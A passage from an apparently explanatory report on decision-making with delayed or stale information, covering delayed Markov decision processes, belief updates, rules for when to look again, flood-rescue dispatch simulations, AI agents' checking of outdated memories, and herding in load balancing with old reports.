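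According to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Bertsekas showed this for late actions in 1987, and Altman and Nain for late observations in 1992. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) covered late observations, late actions and late costs together, for both constant and random delays. In each case, the new process differs from one without delay only in its number of states, so any method for solving ordinary Markov decision processes also works here, at least in principle.

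The trouble is that the number of states grows exponentially with the delay. With |S| original states, |A| actions and a delay of k steps, there are |S| × |A|^k larger states, because each original state must be combined with every possible sequence of the last k actions. The rover has 100 squares and four moves, so a delay of one step gives 400 states, five steps give 102,400, and ten give about 105 million.

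Walsh and colleagues prove that no way of rewriting the problem avoids this growth in every case. In an ordinary process with n states, an action can lead to at most n different sets of odds. They construct a delayed problem in which every sequence of recent actions gives its own odds, so the equivalent process needs at least as many states as there are sequences. They also show that planning with delayed observations is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time as they get larger.

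Randomness makes these problems hard. If the rover always moves as commanded, the operator can replay the three commands from the last known square and work out exactly where it is. Walsh and colleagues propose doing the same when the world is only slightly random, by replaying the most likely result of each action. Their method is guaranteed to find the best plan when there is no randomness, but the guarantee weakens as unexpected results become more common.

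Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, use the same fact to speed up learning. When a late observation arrives, their software matches it with the action the agent took when the observation was made. From the resulting delay-free record, the software learns what to do in the original, small set of states, then uses what it learned to train the agent that has to act under delay. They tested this on simulated robots, including a one-legged hopping robot that scored 2,435 without any delay.

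| Delay | Ignores the delay | Learns from the larger state directly | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 89 | 2,231 | 2,510 |
| 10 steps | 40 | 1,003 | 2,375 |
| 20 steps | 28 | 299 | 1,819 |

The scores are averages over all of training, so they reflect both how fast each agent learned and how well it could hop by the end. The agent in the middle column had all the available information at every delay. It probably scored so badly at 20 steps because it had too many combinations to learn. An agent that ignored the delay failed even at five steps, although Walsh and colleagues note that ignoring a delay can work when the world changes little during it.

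An agent can also wait until its observations have caught up, then act as if there were no delay. Walsh and colleagues point out that this usually wastes time, and that some systems cannot stand still. A self-driving car that has just detected an obstacle is one example.

### The best policy can change

A delay may force even an agent that handles it perfectly to behave differently. *Wait a Second! How Delays Disrupt Optimal Policies* (Dumnich and Wolfe, 2025) proves this with a small game. A shooter and a target each stand in one of three places in a row. At each step the target moves left, moves right or stays put, with equal probability. The shooter has two guns. The Golden Gun kills the target if the shooter and target are in the same place and otherwise does nothing. The Klobb never kills a healthy target in one shot. It takes away three-quarters of the target's health from the same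 place, half from one place away, and a quarter from two.

If the shooter sees the target in the same central place and the information is current, the Golden Gun wins at once. If the information is one step old, the target has only a one-in-three chance of still being there, so the Klobb is the better choice. It takes away at least half of the target's health wherever the target has gone. When only some messages are late, the Klobb becomes the better choice once the chance of a delay passes 80%, where the Golden Gun hits a little less than half the time.

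Dumnich and Wolfe also trained an agent in a more complicated shooting game, with average delays from zero to 1.6 seconds. The policy it learned without delay was best only when there was no delay. That policy relied heavily on a special attack that needed precise aim, and delay hurt it much less when the attack needed less precision. The policy learned at 0.2 seconds was best for average delays of 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, so training with a roughly suitable delay was enough.

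Delay can also change the form of the best policy. In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021) studied actions that take effect several steps late. They prove that an agent can act optimally by choosing actions based only on the original state, rather than the larger one. But its rule generally has to change from step to step, whereas a fixed rule is enough when there is no delay.

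### Carrying a belief forward

The last observation and the actions since then are only raw material. What an agent needs for its decision is a belief, which here means a probability for each state the world might be in now. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, give the standard way to update one, which has two steps. First comes prediction:

predicted(s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × belief(s)

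The sum runs over all states s, and T is the chance of moving from s to s′ after action a. Next, if an observation o has arrived, the software corrects the prediction by multiplying each probability by the chance of seeing o in that state, then rescaling so that they add up to 1:

belief(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × predicted(s′)

Suppose an ambulance crew was known to be busy ten minutes ago, and its "available" signal may have been lost since then. If a busy crew has a 10% chance of finishing in any given minute, then without further news the chance that this crew is still busy is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The map now shows the ambulance moving. If a free crew's vehicle is moving 80% of the time and a busy crew's only 20%, this observation lowers the chance that the crew is busy to 12%.

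Without the prediction step, the software would start from the old belief that the crew are certainly busy, and no correction can change a probability of 100%. Chattopadhayay and Halder made this mistake in an earlier version of their algorithm, and they point out that it gives a wrong belief whenever the world can change between observations. The river formula is also a prediction step, but it uses a bell curve instead of a list of states.

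Their software keeps the belief outside the language model and gives the model only the current probabilities, not the log of past actions and observations. In tests on two small problems, agents using this software did better than agents that reasoned over the raw log or tracked their uncertainty in words. But the software had a correct model of how each environment worked. An agent booking a restaurant would first need a good estimate of how quickly tables get booked.

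Late reports complicate the update. If every report describes the whole state, as a van's position might, the software can ignore an old report that arrives after a newer one. But if each report records one person arriving at or leaving a flood shelter, a late one changes the count even when newer ones are already in. Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, handle this by saving the belief from just before the earliest missing report. Until that report arrives, the software uses predictions in its place. It then returns to the saved belief and recomputes everything after it. Agents trained with a wide range of delays did well when delays were shorter than in training, and lost little performance when they were longer.

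Robot builders use a simpler version of prediction. Some robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into a short series of movements. The robot carries out one series while the model computes the next, so the arm has moved by the time the new series is ready. *VLASH* (2025) adds the remaining movements to the arm's current position and has the model plan from there. If the arm is at 30 cm and has three 1 cm movements left, the model plans from 33 cm. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that this method works for robots whose commands specify positions, but is only approximate if they specify speeds or forces.

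The sum covers only the robot's own body. If someone moves the cup the arm is reaching for, the model still plans from the old image. *EagleVLA* (2026) reports that the method works worse as the delay grows, and adds a small predictor of how the robot's movements will change its surroundings. The predictor can allow for a cup that the arm is about to push. But, as with the river's movement in the final hour, it is hard to predict whether a person will pick up the cup after the last image.

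## Deciding when to look again

An agent can predict what has changed since its last observation, but its predictions become less reliable over time, so it eventually has to look again. Each new observation takes resources, such as a drone flight, a phone call or a few thousand tokens. The table shows four rules for deciding when to look again, using the river example from the previous section.

| Rule | When the dispatcher reads the gauge | Main weakness |
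|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Every hour | Wastes readings when the river is low, and takes too few when it is near the limit |
| Contradicted prediction | When another report differs from the forecast by more than 15 cm | Depends on another report arriving |
| Computed deadline | When the risk that the river has passed the limit reaches 1% | Needs a good model of how the river moves |
| Value of information | When a reading should improve the decision by more than it costs | Also needs a price for every outcome |

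### Fixed intervals and contradicted predictions

A fixed interval needs no model of the world, but someone has to choose its length. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* reports that when a user asks an agent to wait for an email or a price drop, some agents give up after a few checks, while others check so often that they fill their context. The paper proposes SentinelStep, which estimates an interval from the task, treating email differently from quarterly earnings, and then adjusts it based on what it observes. On simulated tasks lasting two hours, SentinelStep raised the success rate from 5.6% to 38.9%. It also resets the agent to a saved state between checks, which keeps the context from overflowing, so better timing doesn't account for all of the improvement.

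The second rule uses information that arrives anyway. The dispatcher forecasts the river's level and, when a passing boat crew reports a depth, compares the two. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, a proper reading is worth taking. Chang traces this approach to a 2004 system that Jain, Chang and Wang built for streams of sensor data. It contacted a sensor only when the difference threatened the precision a user had asked for.

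In one test of this rule, Chang simulated a surge from a levee in 20 rescue missions, with a rough depth report arriving two seconds later. In 19 of them, the software requested a gauge reading one second after the report. Switching this trigger off made no measurable difference to the missions' overall results, but switching off the triggers based on predicted risk raised the share of orders carried out on stale information by 0.36 percentage points.

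If no boat crew passes the bridge, nothing contradicts the forecast, however wrong it is. A deadline for checking again avoids this problem because it depends only on the time.

### A deadline computed from the risk

Suppose the dispatcher will accept a risk p that the river is above the limit when the boat goes. In the simplest river model, the risk after s hours is Φ(−d/(σ√s)), where d is the distance below the limit at the last reading and σ is the volatility. Let z be the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability p. It is 2.33 for a risk of 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. The risk stays within p as long as

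d / (σ√s) ≥ z

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the greatest acceptable age:

s ≤ d² / (σ²z²)

When the river is 20 cm below the limit and its volatility is 10 cm per square-root hour, d²/σ² is four hours. Dividing by z² for a 1% risk gives 0.74 hours, or about 44 minutes, between looks. If the river is still 20 cm below the limit at every reading, the dispatcher needs to look 33 times a day. A 0.1% risk shortens the interval to 0.42 hours, which means 58 looks a day.

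Cutting the risk to a tenth therefore takes less than twice as many looks. But the number of looks grows without bound as the accepted risk approaches zero. Chang proves that no other timing can avoid this growth if the river is never seen farther than d from the limit and a boat may have to leave at any moment without warning.

The distance from the limit matters even more, because the formula squares it. For a 1% risk, a river 40 cm below the limit needs checking about every three hours, and one 10 cm below every 11 minutes. At 1 cm the deadline is about seven seconds, which may be less time than a reading takes. In that case, Chang's software holds the boat or passes the decision to a human commander.

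The deadline also changes with the situation:

- If readings take more than 44 minutes to arrive, no schedule can achieve a 1% risk at 20 cm.
- If the water has to stay below the limit for the whole trip, the dispatcher uses the z for half the accepted risk. The deadline falls from 44 to 36 minutes, and the boat has to finish its trip by then.
- If the river is also rising steadily by 5 cm an hour, the deadline for a single moment falls to 33 minutes.

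The accepted risk should depend on the harm a mistake would do. Suppose losing a boat costs 1,000 units and a safe detour costs 100. Wrongly choosing the fast route then costs 900 units more than the detour. If the dispatcher can accept an expected loss of 9 units from such mistakes, the accepted risk is 9/900, or 1%. A more valuable boat would lower the accepted risk and bring the deadline forward.

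Looking when each deadline arrives takes fewer looks than a fixed interval if the deadlines vary, because a fixed interval has to be as short as the day's shortest deadline. If a day consists of seven three-hour deadlines and six half-hour ones, one after another, looking at the end of each takes 13 looks, while looking every half hour takes 48. If all the deadlines are about the same length, a fixed interval works almost as well.

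The volatility of most systems isn't known in advance. *Certified World Models as Sensing Clocks* (Wang, 2026) describes a way to set deadlines from past errors instead, using a world model, a program that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. Wang measured how large the model's errors became after one step, two steps and so on, and set the deadline at the last step where a cautious estimate of the error was still acceptable. This allowed only two or three steps between looks. A formula based only on how quickly small errors grow would have allowed about ten times as many.

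Wang also compared rules on an artificial problem in which some periods were calm and others eventful, and a cue beforehand hinted at which was coming. Each rule could look about once every 15 steps. In eventful periods, a fixed interval let the error grow too large in up to 71.5% of cases, compared with up to 36.4% for a rule that averaged over calm and eventful possibilities and up to 16.3% for the computed deadline. But two other rules that gave extra weight to bad outcomes did about as well as the deadline, so the advantage probably came from preparing for the bad case, with or without a deadline. In another test, where every rule looked about every second step, the fixed interval was just as good.

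### What an observation is worth

A deadline takes no account of what the dispatcher would do with a new reading. The *value of information* does. It is the expected loss from the best choice now, minus the expected loss if the dispatcher looks first and then chooses:

value = loss(best choice now) − average loss(best choice after looking)

The average weights each possible result of the observation by how likely it is. A look is worthwhile if its value outweighs the time and resources it takes.

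The boat is worth 1,000 units and the detour costs 100, so without looking, the detour is better than the fast route only if the risk is above 10%. If a drone could show for certain whether the river is over the limit, the dispatcher would take the detour only when it was needed.

| Age of the last reading | Risk | Best choice now | Expected loss now | Expected loss after looking | Value of looking |
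|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.28% | Fast route | 22.8 | 2.3 | 20.5 |
| 4 hours | 15.87% | Detour | 100 | 15.9 | 84.1 |
| 16 hours | 30.85% | Detour | 100 | 30.9 | 69.1 |

If the flight costs 30 units, the dispatcher should send the drone after four hours but not after one. By 16 hours the flight is worth less again, even though the dispatcher knows less about the river. The flight is worth most, at 90 units, when the risk is 10% and the two routes are equally good.

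The dispatcher might have a blurry camera upstream instead of the drone. The reading is four hours old and the risk is about 16%. There is a one in four chance that the camera shows fast water, which would raise the risk to 28%. Otherwise the risk falls to 12%. Both figures are above 10%, so the dispatcher takes the detour and loses 100 units whatever the camera shows. The picture would improve the dispatcher's estimate of the river, but it is worth nothing for this decision. Similarly, phoning van A's driver for a position is pointless if van A is the only van available.

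The calculation can also help choose between sources. Chang's software can pay for a cheap gauge reading or an expensive drone flight. It first rules out any source whose result couldn't justify going ahead, then picks the one with the greatest value after costs. When Chang had it always take the cheapest source instead, it chose the gauge in all 27 cases where conditions were outside the model's competence, such as debris blocking a channel, even though the gauge could not settle the question. Spending fell by 86%, but the share of orders carried out on stale information rose from 0.30% to 0.62%.

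The method needs a probability and a numerical value for every outcome, and people may disagree about what value to give a delayed rescue. This version also considers only the decision at hand, so it gives no value to a reading that would help only with the next boat.

### A test in simulated floods

These tests used Flood-SAR, a simulator of drones, rescue boats, ambulances and ground teams working in a flooded river delta. The map and water flow data are real, but the missions and equipment failures are simulated. In the main comparison, each mission had 240 people to rescue.

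Chang compared three refresh rules. The first was to look every 600 seconds. The second was to follow a clock loosely based on Wang's deadlines. The third, adaptive refresh, was to look when the predicted risk became too high, a report contradicted a prediction, conditions went beyond what the model could handle, or the rules for an action required fresh evidence. It used the value of information to decide whether a look was worthwhile. Chang chose the settings using other missions, then ran each rule on the same 80 new ones with everything else unchanged.

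| Average per mission | Adaptive | Every 600 seconds | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of looking | 3.8 | 2.7 | 67.8 |
| Stale executions | 0.063% | 0.215% | 6.574% |
| Proposed irreversible actions carried out | 97.2% | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| People rescued | 197.95 | 201.15 | 201.95 |

A stale execution is an action carried out even though the information behind it was no longer true. Adaptive refresh cut stale executions by about 70% compared with refreshing at a fixed interval, but it used more resources to look and rescued 3.2 fewer people per mission (uncertainty range 1.4 to 5.1).

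One reason is that only about one action in 465 was stale with the fixed interval, so preventing all of them could not have saved many people. Adaptive refresh also held back more actions. About 4.5 of those per mission would have been fine, compared with none under the fixed interval, and people kept waiting while those actions were held.

Stale executions alone are also a poor measure of success. The clock had by far the most, yet it rescued the most people. In the missions Chang used for tuning, software that never looked had no stale executions because it carried out about 1% of the proposed actions, and it rescued only 60 of the 240 people. Looking every five seconds was no better. It cost over 100 times as much as looking every 600 seconds, and 42% of its executions were stale, which Chang puts down to delays in the reports.

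Adaptive refresh did better in Chang's separate experiment on repairs, which used smaller missions and a different adaptive policy. It rescued 3.16 people per mission, compared with 2.60 for the 600-second interval. A less cautious version might have done better in the main comparison too. Before choosing a rule, an operator needs to know how often stale information causes harm and how much harm waiting causes.

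### What agents check when they can check only a little

Language-model agents usually decide what to check without any such calculation. Cheng and colleagues found that, even with time-stamps, none of the 2025 models they tested scored above 65% for matching people's choices about when to check again. Random guessing scores 50%. *Words to World* (2026) tested newer models in a simulated home that keeps changing while the agent thinks. An agent might have to check a room again after adjusting a device, or cancel a scheduled action that has become unsafe. Claude Code running Opus 5 met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 8.

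An agent with many memories must also choose which ones to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories from earlier work for a business with falling results. Each memory linked to its source record, and the agent could open two of these records before acting. According to one memory, a targeted discount had driven customers away and the business must not use it again. A newer record had withdrawn this ban, and an agent that followed the link would see the withdrawal. Then a competitor cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

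The agents usually obeyed the withdrawn ban without checking it. They followed it in 77.3% of cases in the first run, 74.7% in a repeat with new wording, and 74.7% in a different setting that involved choosing a supplier. These runs used six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5. Ten other models made the same mistake in 63% of cases.

The models understood the correction when they saw it. In the first run, all 32 agents that opened the right record and saw the withdrawal acted on it. When Nakayashiki used one of the agent's two checks to open that record, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. This isn't a practical remedy, because it requires knowing in advance which memory is out of date. But it shows that two checks were enough if the agent used one of them on the right record.

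With fewer than four checks, agents opened the critical record less often than they would have by choosing at random:

| Records the agent could open | Opened the critical record | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

In earlier work, Nakayashiki found that agents mostly check memories that support the plan they already have. That would explain why they skip checking a ban on something they don't intend to do, although the experiments do not establish the cause.

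One sentence telling the agent to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on an action it is considering raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 16 out of 150 to all 150. A similar sentence telling agents to prefer the oldest memories had no effect. Adding the date of the latest source record to every memory did not measurably help either; a date can show that a record has changed, but not whether the change matters.

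The rule in the successful sentence works like a rough estimate of the value of information. If a ban is all that rules out an attractive option, learning that someone has lifted it could change the decision. But the test suited the rule well, because the six memories included only three constraints and the outdated one concerned the most tempting option. With hundreds of constraints in memory, an agent following the rule could easily use its checks on bans that still hold.

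The wording of such instructions also matters, and its effect varies by model. In a follow-up, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026), Nakayashiki let agents open only one record and placed a note among their memories saying which to check first. Claude Opus 5 opened the intended record in all 40 runs when the note described the kind of record to look for, and in none when it gave only the record's number. The GPT-5.6 models followed both kinds of note. Across six models, the description worked better by 35 points, but across nine others the difference was only 7 points and could have been chance. So a developer would have to test any such instruction on the model that will use it.

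A small checking budget can also lead an agent to act without enough evidence. *Safe Under Budget?* tested web agents running on a small, 7-billion-parameter model. The agents sometimes completed actions with side effects without seeing the evidence the task required. This was clearest when they could check only some of the evidence.

### When the environment reports its own changes

An agent can check less often if it gets an alert when something changes. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, such as watching a stock until it reaches $500. One version of the agent could only sleep for a chosen time and then look at the page again. The other had a tool that watched the page and woke the agent when the change it was waiting for appeared. On tasks stretched to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69% with the watching tool and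 56% with the sleeping one. The watching tool also cut the cost from $4.65 to $0.48, because the model didn't have to keep reading the page to find that nothing had happened.

The environment can also report the effects of the agent's own actions. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 142 failed tasks and found that agents sometimes lose track of where they are, for instance which folder they are working in. They modified the environments to state explicitly when the agent's location changes. Together with other improvements, such as having the software do calculations and check rules, this raised success rates by 6.7% to 12.5% on average without any change to the models. It is not clear how much of the gain came from reporting location changes.

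Such reports cover only what the environment makes visible. In one SentinelBench task, the user wants to know when a colleague sends a file, but the chat list does not show attachments, so the agent has to open each conversation. If no report arrives, it may mean that nothing has changed or that the report got lost, as with the ambulance crews in London whose "available" signals never arrived. An agent that relies on reports therefore still needs a deadline for checking itself if it receives none.

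## What delayed reports do to dispatch decisions

A dispatcher has to assign some jobs before the next report arrives, however well it times its observations. Suppose two vehicles are free, and the last reports put one 1.0 km from a caller and the other 1.4 km away. Since then, each distance has drifted at random, with a standard deviation that is 0.2 km after one minute and grows with the square root of the time elapsed. The dispatcher sends the vehicle that was reported nearer, which is a mistake if the other one is now closer.

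The decision depends on the gap between the two distances, which was 0.4 km. If the vehicles move independently, both drifts add to the uncertainty, and after s minutes the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(2s) km. The chance that it has reversed is

risk = Φ(−0.4 / (0.2 × √(2s)))

| Age of the reports | Chance of sending the wrong vehicle | Average extra distance when wrong | Average extra distance over all calls |
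|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0.2% | 40 m | under 1 m |
| 1 minute | 8% | 130 m | 10 m |
| 4 minutes | 24% | 330 m | 80 m |

Between one minute and four, the chance of a mistake triples, but the average extra distance grows eightfold because the mistakes also get bigger.

Old reports do more harm when the vehicles are at similar distances. If the second vehicle had been 1.1 km away instead of 1.4, the chance of a mistake after one minute would rise from 8% to 36%, and the average extra distance from 10 m to 70 m. If the vehicle 1.4 km away is parked, only the other vehicle's distance changes, and the chance of a mistake after one minute falls from 8% to 2.3%.

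### Delays in working fleets

Vehicles follow roads, so their driving distance from a caller can jump. *Understanding the Dynamics of Drivers' Locations for Passengers Pickup Performance* (Rathore, Zonoozi and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can happen at Grab, a ride-hailing service in Singapore. The driver with the shortest estimated arrival time may be on a highway and miss the next turn, in which case a slower driver nearby would have arrived first. At 80 km/h, a car covers more than 200 metres in ten seconds, so it can pass the turn during even a short delay.

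Rathore and colleagues searched a month of Grab's bookings for places on highways where drivers had often arrived late. They divided the map into squares about 150 metres wide and picked out those where at least 100 bookings had ended with the driver more than five minutes late. Many of these squares were near intersections, which fits the idea that drivers were missing turns, although they note that there may be other causes.

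*New Heuristics for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2024) reports that the most popular dispatch rule in the research literature is to send the closest available ambulance. Like London's software, this rule depends on knowing where each ambulance is and whether it is free. An available ambulance's position can change quickly, because ambulances count as available while driving back to their stations.

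*MARTA Reach* (Van Hentenryck, Riley and colleagues, 2026) reports on a six-month trial in Atlanta in 2022, in which 16 shuttles took passengers to and from rail stations, bus stops and other places nearby. Software chose a shuttle for each request, and the driver then had to respond in an app. Slow responses after the software's decision were probably the trial's most serious operational problem. In the 4,678 cases where an idle shuttle had a single request to serve, drivers responded within 19 seconds half the time, but the average was 45 seconds, and about one in 12 responses took more than two minutes.

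These delays can lead a dispatch system to choose the wrong shuttle even when every position is correct. Suppose shuttle X is two minutes from a passenger and shuttle Y is three minutes away. If X's driver takes more than two minutes to respond, and Y's driver would have taken 19 seconds, Y would have arrived first. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026), which simulated the service with the measured delays, notes that drivers sometimes took longer to respond than to reach the passenger.

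On 17 May, the software began signing off drivers of empty shuttles who did not respond within five minutes, a limit later cut to four. It exempted the last available shuttle in each zone.

| Driver's response time | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 69 s | 38 s |
| Median | 24 s | 18 s |
| Longest | 1,015 s | 661 s |

The service areas had expanded the day before, so the new rule may not account for all of the improvement. The median hardly changed, which suggests that the rule mostly shortened the longest delays.

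None of these figures measures how often an old position leads a dispatcher to send the wrong vehicle. A direct test would replay the same calls several times, delaying the positions by a different amount each time. Chang's flood simulations came close, but they counted stale executions of all kinds. The 8% and 24% above therefore describe the model, and a real fleet could do better or worse.

### Spotting a wrong position

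The Atlanta trial also had a way to catch some bad positions. The app tracked each shuttle by GPS, and drivers used it to confirm when they had reached a stop. Four weeks after the launch, the developers added a warning that turned a shuttle red on the dispatchers' map if its driver reported being at a stop more than 400 metres from its GPS position. A dispatcher then contacted the driver to correct the problem.

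This check detects when two sources disagree, which doesn't require knowing where the shuttle really is. But it can't show which source is wrong. The driver may have confirmed an arrival too early, or the GPS position may be old, so someone has to ask which it is.

The 400-metre margin allows for ordinary GPS errors, but it also means the check misses mistakes smaller than that. Stops were on average about 150 metres from the nearest other stop, so a driver could wait at the wrong one without showing up in red. The check also cannot be used for a shuttle between stops, because the driver has not reported a location to compare with the GPS.

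### Many decisions from one report

When many people act on the same report, their actions can make it out of date. Suppose a company's electric vans can charge at three stations. A map that updates every ten minutes shows two vans waiting at station A, three at B and four at C. Before the next update, six more drivers need to charge, and each chooses a station separately. For simplicity, we assume no van leaves a queue in the meantime.

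If all six go to station A, the first finds two vans ahead and the last finds seven, for an average of 4.5. If they ignored the map and chose at random, the average would be 3.8. If each driver instead picked two stations at random and went to the one with the shorter queue on the map, A would attract two-thirds of the drivers, B a third and C none.

The table shows the average number of vans ahead of each driver, depending on how many drivers choose before the map updates.

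| Rule | 2 drivers | 6 drivers | 12 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the shortest queue on the map | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Pick two stations at random and go to the shorter queue | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Pick one station at random | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

With two drivers, the map is still a good guide. With six, it helps only if the drivers use it sparingly. With 12, they would do better to ignore it than to follow either of the first two rules.

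Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* reports the same pattern in a model of computer servers. Jobs arrive at random, and each goes to one of n servers, which take one unit of time on average to finish a job. The average arrival rate is λn, where λ is less than 1, so the servers can keep up if the jobs are spread out well. The server for each job is chosen without coordination with other jobs, using only a bulletin board, an imaginary list of queue lengths that updates every T units of time.

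With 100 servers and λ = 0.9, 90 jobs arrive per unit of time. Suppose ten servers are idle when the board updates. If every job goes to a server that looks idle, each of the ten receives nine jobs per unit of time but can finish only about one. The board still shows them as idle until the next update, so jobs keep going to them while other servers run out of work. Mitzenmacher calls this herd behaviour and compares it to shoppers rushing to a newly opened supermarket checkout.

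Choosing between two random servers limits the rush. If a share b of the servers look idle, a job that looks at d random servers has a chance of 1 − (1 − b)^d of finding at least one of them. The arrival rate at each server that looks idle is therefore

arrival rate = λ × (1 − (1 − b)^d) / b

| Rule | Jobs per unit of time at each server that looks idle |
|---|---|
| One random server | 0.90 |
| Shorter of two random queues | 1.71 |
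| Shortest of three random queues | 2.44 |
| Shortest queue on the board | 9.00 |

With two choices, the idle servers still get more than their share of jobs, but their queues grow by only about 0.7 jobs per unit of time, compared with eight when every job follows the board. A third choice helps when the information is fresh but causes more crowding when it is old. In Mitzenmacher's simulations, two choices did much better than three over a wide range of update intervals.

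At this load, jobs assigned at random take an average of 10 units of time from arrival to completion, however old the information is. When the queue lengths used for each job were exactly one unit of time old, choosing between two servers cut the average to 3.2 units. The average rose to 4.9 units with a delay of five and 6.7 with a delay of ten. Sending each job to the shortest queue was best with current information, but soon became worse than choosing at random as the delay grew.

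Dahlin (1998), in *Interpreting Stale Load Information*, points out that the two-choice rule works well only within a range of update intervals. In one of Mitzenmacher's workloads with 100 servers, choosing the shortest queue on the board beat the two-choice rule by more than 70% when the update interval was less than a tenth of a unit. The two-choice rule beat random choice up to an interval of about 36 units, but at 100 units random choice was twice as good as the two-choice rule.

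How old a report can be before it causes problems depends on how quickly decisions follow one another. In the experiments in *Network Load Balancing Methods* (2017), choosing the shortest reported queue worked worse than choosing at random when updates came every four seconds. *PSP* (2026) describes the same herding in data centres, where network switches choose paths for packets using reports only microseconds or tens of microseconds old. A taxi company that makes two assignments between reports may have no herding problem even if the reports are minutes old.

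### Why traffic swings between routes

In Mitzenmacher's model, a job stays in the queue it joins, whereas drivers on a road network can keep changing routes. Fischer and Vöcking (2005), in *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, studied drivers who do this using travel times from a board that updates periodically. At random moments, each driver looks at another route and may switch to it. Their model has so many drivers that no single one affects the traffic.

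They show that if drivers always switch to a route that looks faster, traffic swings back and forth between routes however often the board updates. Suppose 100 drivers use two identical roads, with 60 on the first and 40 on the second. Each extra driver adds 12 seconds to the journey, so the first road takes four minutes longer. If half of the drivers on each road reconsider before the board updates, 30 move from the first road to the second and none move back, which leaves 30 on the first and 70 on the second.

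If drivers always switch to the faster road, all 30 on the first road move to the second, which becomes the crowded one. After the next update, all 35 drivers on the second road move to the first. Suppose instead that each driver switches with a probability of 5% for every minute the faster road would save. The saving is four minutes at first, so the probability is 20% and only six of the 30 drivers move.

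| Updates | Drivers on the first road if they always switch | Drivers on the first road if they switch with a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 30 | 54 |
| 2 | 65 | 52 |
| 3 | 33 | 51 |
| 4 | 66 | 50 |

With the drivers who always switch, the number on each road ends up swinging between about 33 and 67. More frequent updates reduce the swings but don't stop them. If only a tenth of the drivers reconsidered between updates, the number would still swing between about 47 and 53, because drivers keep switching for a while after the roads have become equally fast.

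The second group settles down because fewer drivers switch as the difference shrinks. Fischer and Vöcking prove that, as long as updates are not too far apart, traffic across a whole network also approaches a state in which no driver can save time by switching.

Fischer and Vöcking found that drivers need to be more cautious about switching roads the older their information can get and the more steeply travel times rise with traffic. If each extra driver added a minute instead of 12 seconds, the first road would start out 20 minutes slower. With a 5% chance of switching per minute saved, everyone who reconsidered would switch, and the swings would return. To prevent this, the drivers would need a lower chance of switching per minute saved, or fresher information.

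### Spreading out the decisions

A single dispatcher can avoid much of this crowding by counting its own assignments. If the company directs all six vans to charging stations itself, it can add one to a station's queue count each time it sends a van there. The map would soon show equal queues, and the average number of vans ahead would fall to 3.3. With 12 vans, the average would be 4.4, lower than under any rule in the table.

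Mitzenmacher tested a method in which a shared board of server loads adds each new job immediately but removes finished jobs only at the next update. With many servers and long intervals between updates, this did substantially better than sending each job to the less loaded of two randomly chosen servers. The developers of TranSend, an early web system, adopted essentially the same method after their queue lengths began to swing rapidly. The dispatcher still needs regular reports, because the count becomes too high as jobs finish between updates.

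This works less well with several dispatchers, since each one misses the others' assignments. *Online Distributed Job Dispatching with Outdated and Partially-Observable Information* (Hong, Lv et al., 2020) studies wireless access points that send jobs from people's phones to nearby servers. Each access point regularly broadcasts which servers it is using and which jobs are still on their way. The broadcasts reach the others late, but still let them allow for jobs that have not yet reached a queue. In simulations based on records of jobs at Google, this method cut the average response time by up to 20.67% compared with simpler rules. It also planned ahead and allowed for random delays, so the broadcasts do not account for the whole gain.

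When only one job can use a resource, a dispatcher can reserve it. As soon as someone assigns van A, the system marks it as taken, and nobody else can assign it. All dispatchers must use the same current record of reservations, or two of them may reserve the same van. Reservations also need a time limit in case the driver never responds. Atlanta's software avoided conflicts within each batch of requests by choosing routes for all shuttles together and giving each shuttle exactly one route.

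Without a shared record, dispatchers can use randomness to avoid all making the same choice. The two-choice rule is one way to do this, and it also saves messages. *Load Balancing Policies in Heterogeneous Systems* (2025) notes that finding the shortest of n queues can take 2n messages per request, a question and an answer for each server. Asking only two random servers takes four messages.

Mitzenmacher found that crowding also falls when jobs are assigned using information of different ages. When the age varied randomly around an average of T, jobs arriving together were assigned using different queue lengths, so they went to different servers. Some assignments also used very recent information, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. Having each server update the board at its own random times did not help much, because all the jobs were still assigned using the same board.

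Dahlin's method responds less to reported queue lengths as the reports age. From those lengths, the update interval and the expected arrival rate, it calculates how many jobs each server should receive for the queues to be equal at the next update. It then assigns each job to a server at random, in those proportions.

Suppose the company expects six more drivers at the charging stations before the next update. With nine vans already waiting, there will be 15 in total, or five per station. Station A therefore needs three of the six drivers, B two and C one. If the company expects 60 drivers, each station should end up with 23 vans, and the current difference between the stations hardly matters.

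| Drivers expected before the next update | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B | Chance of choosing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
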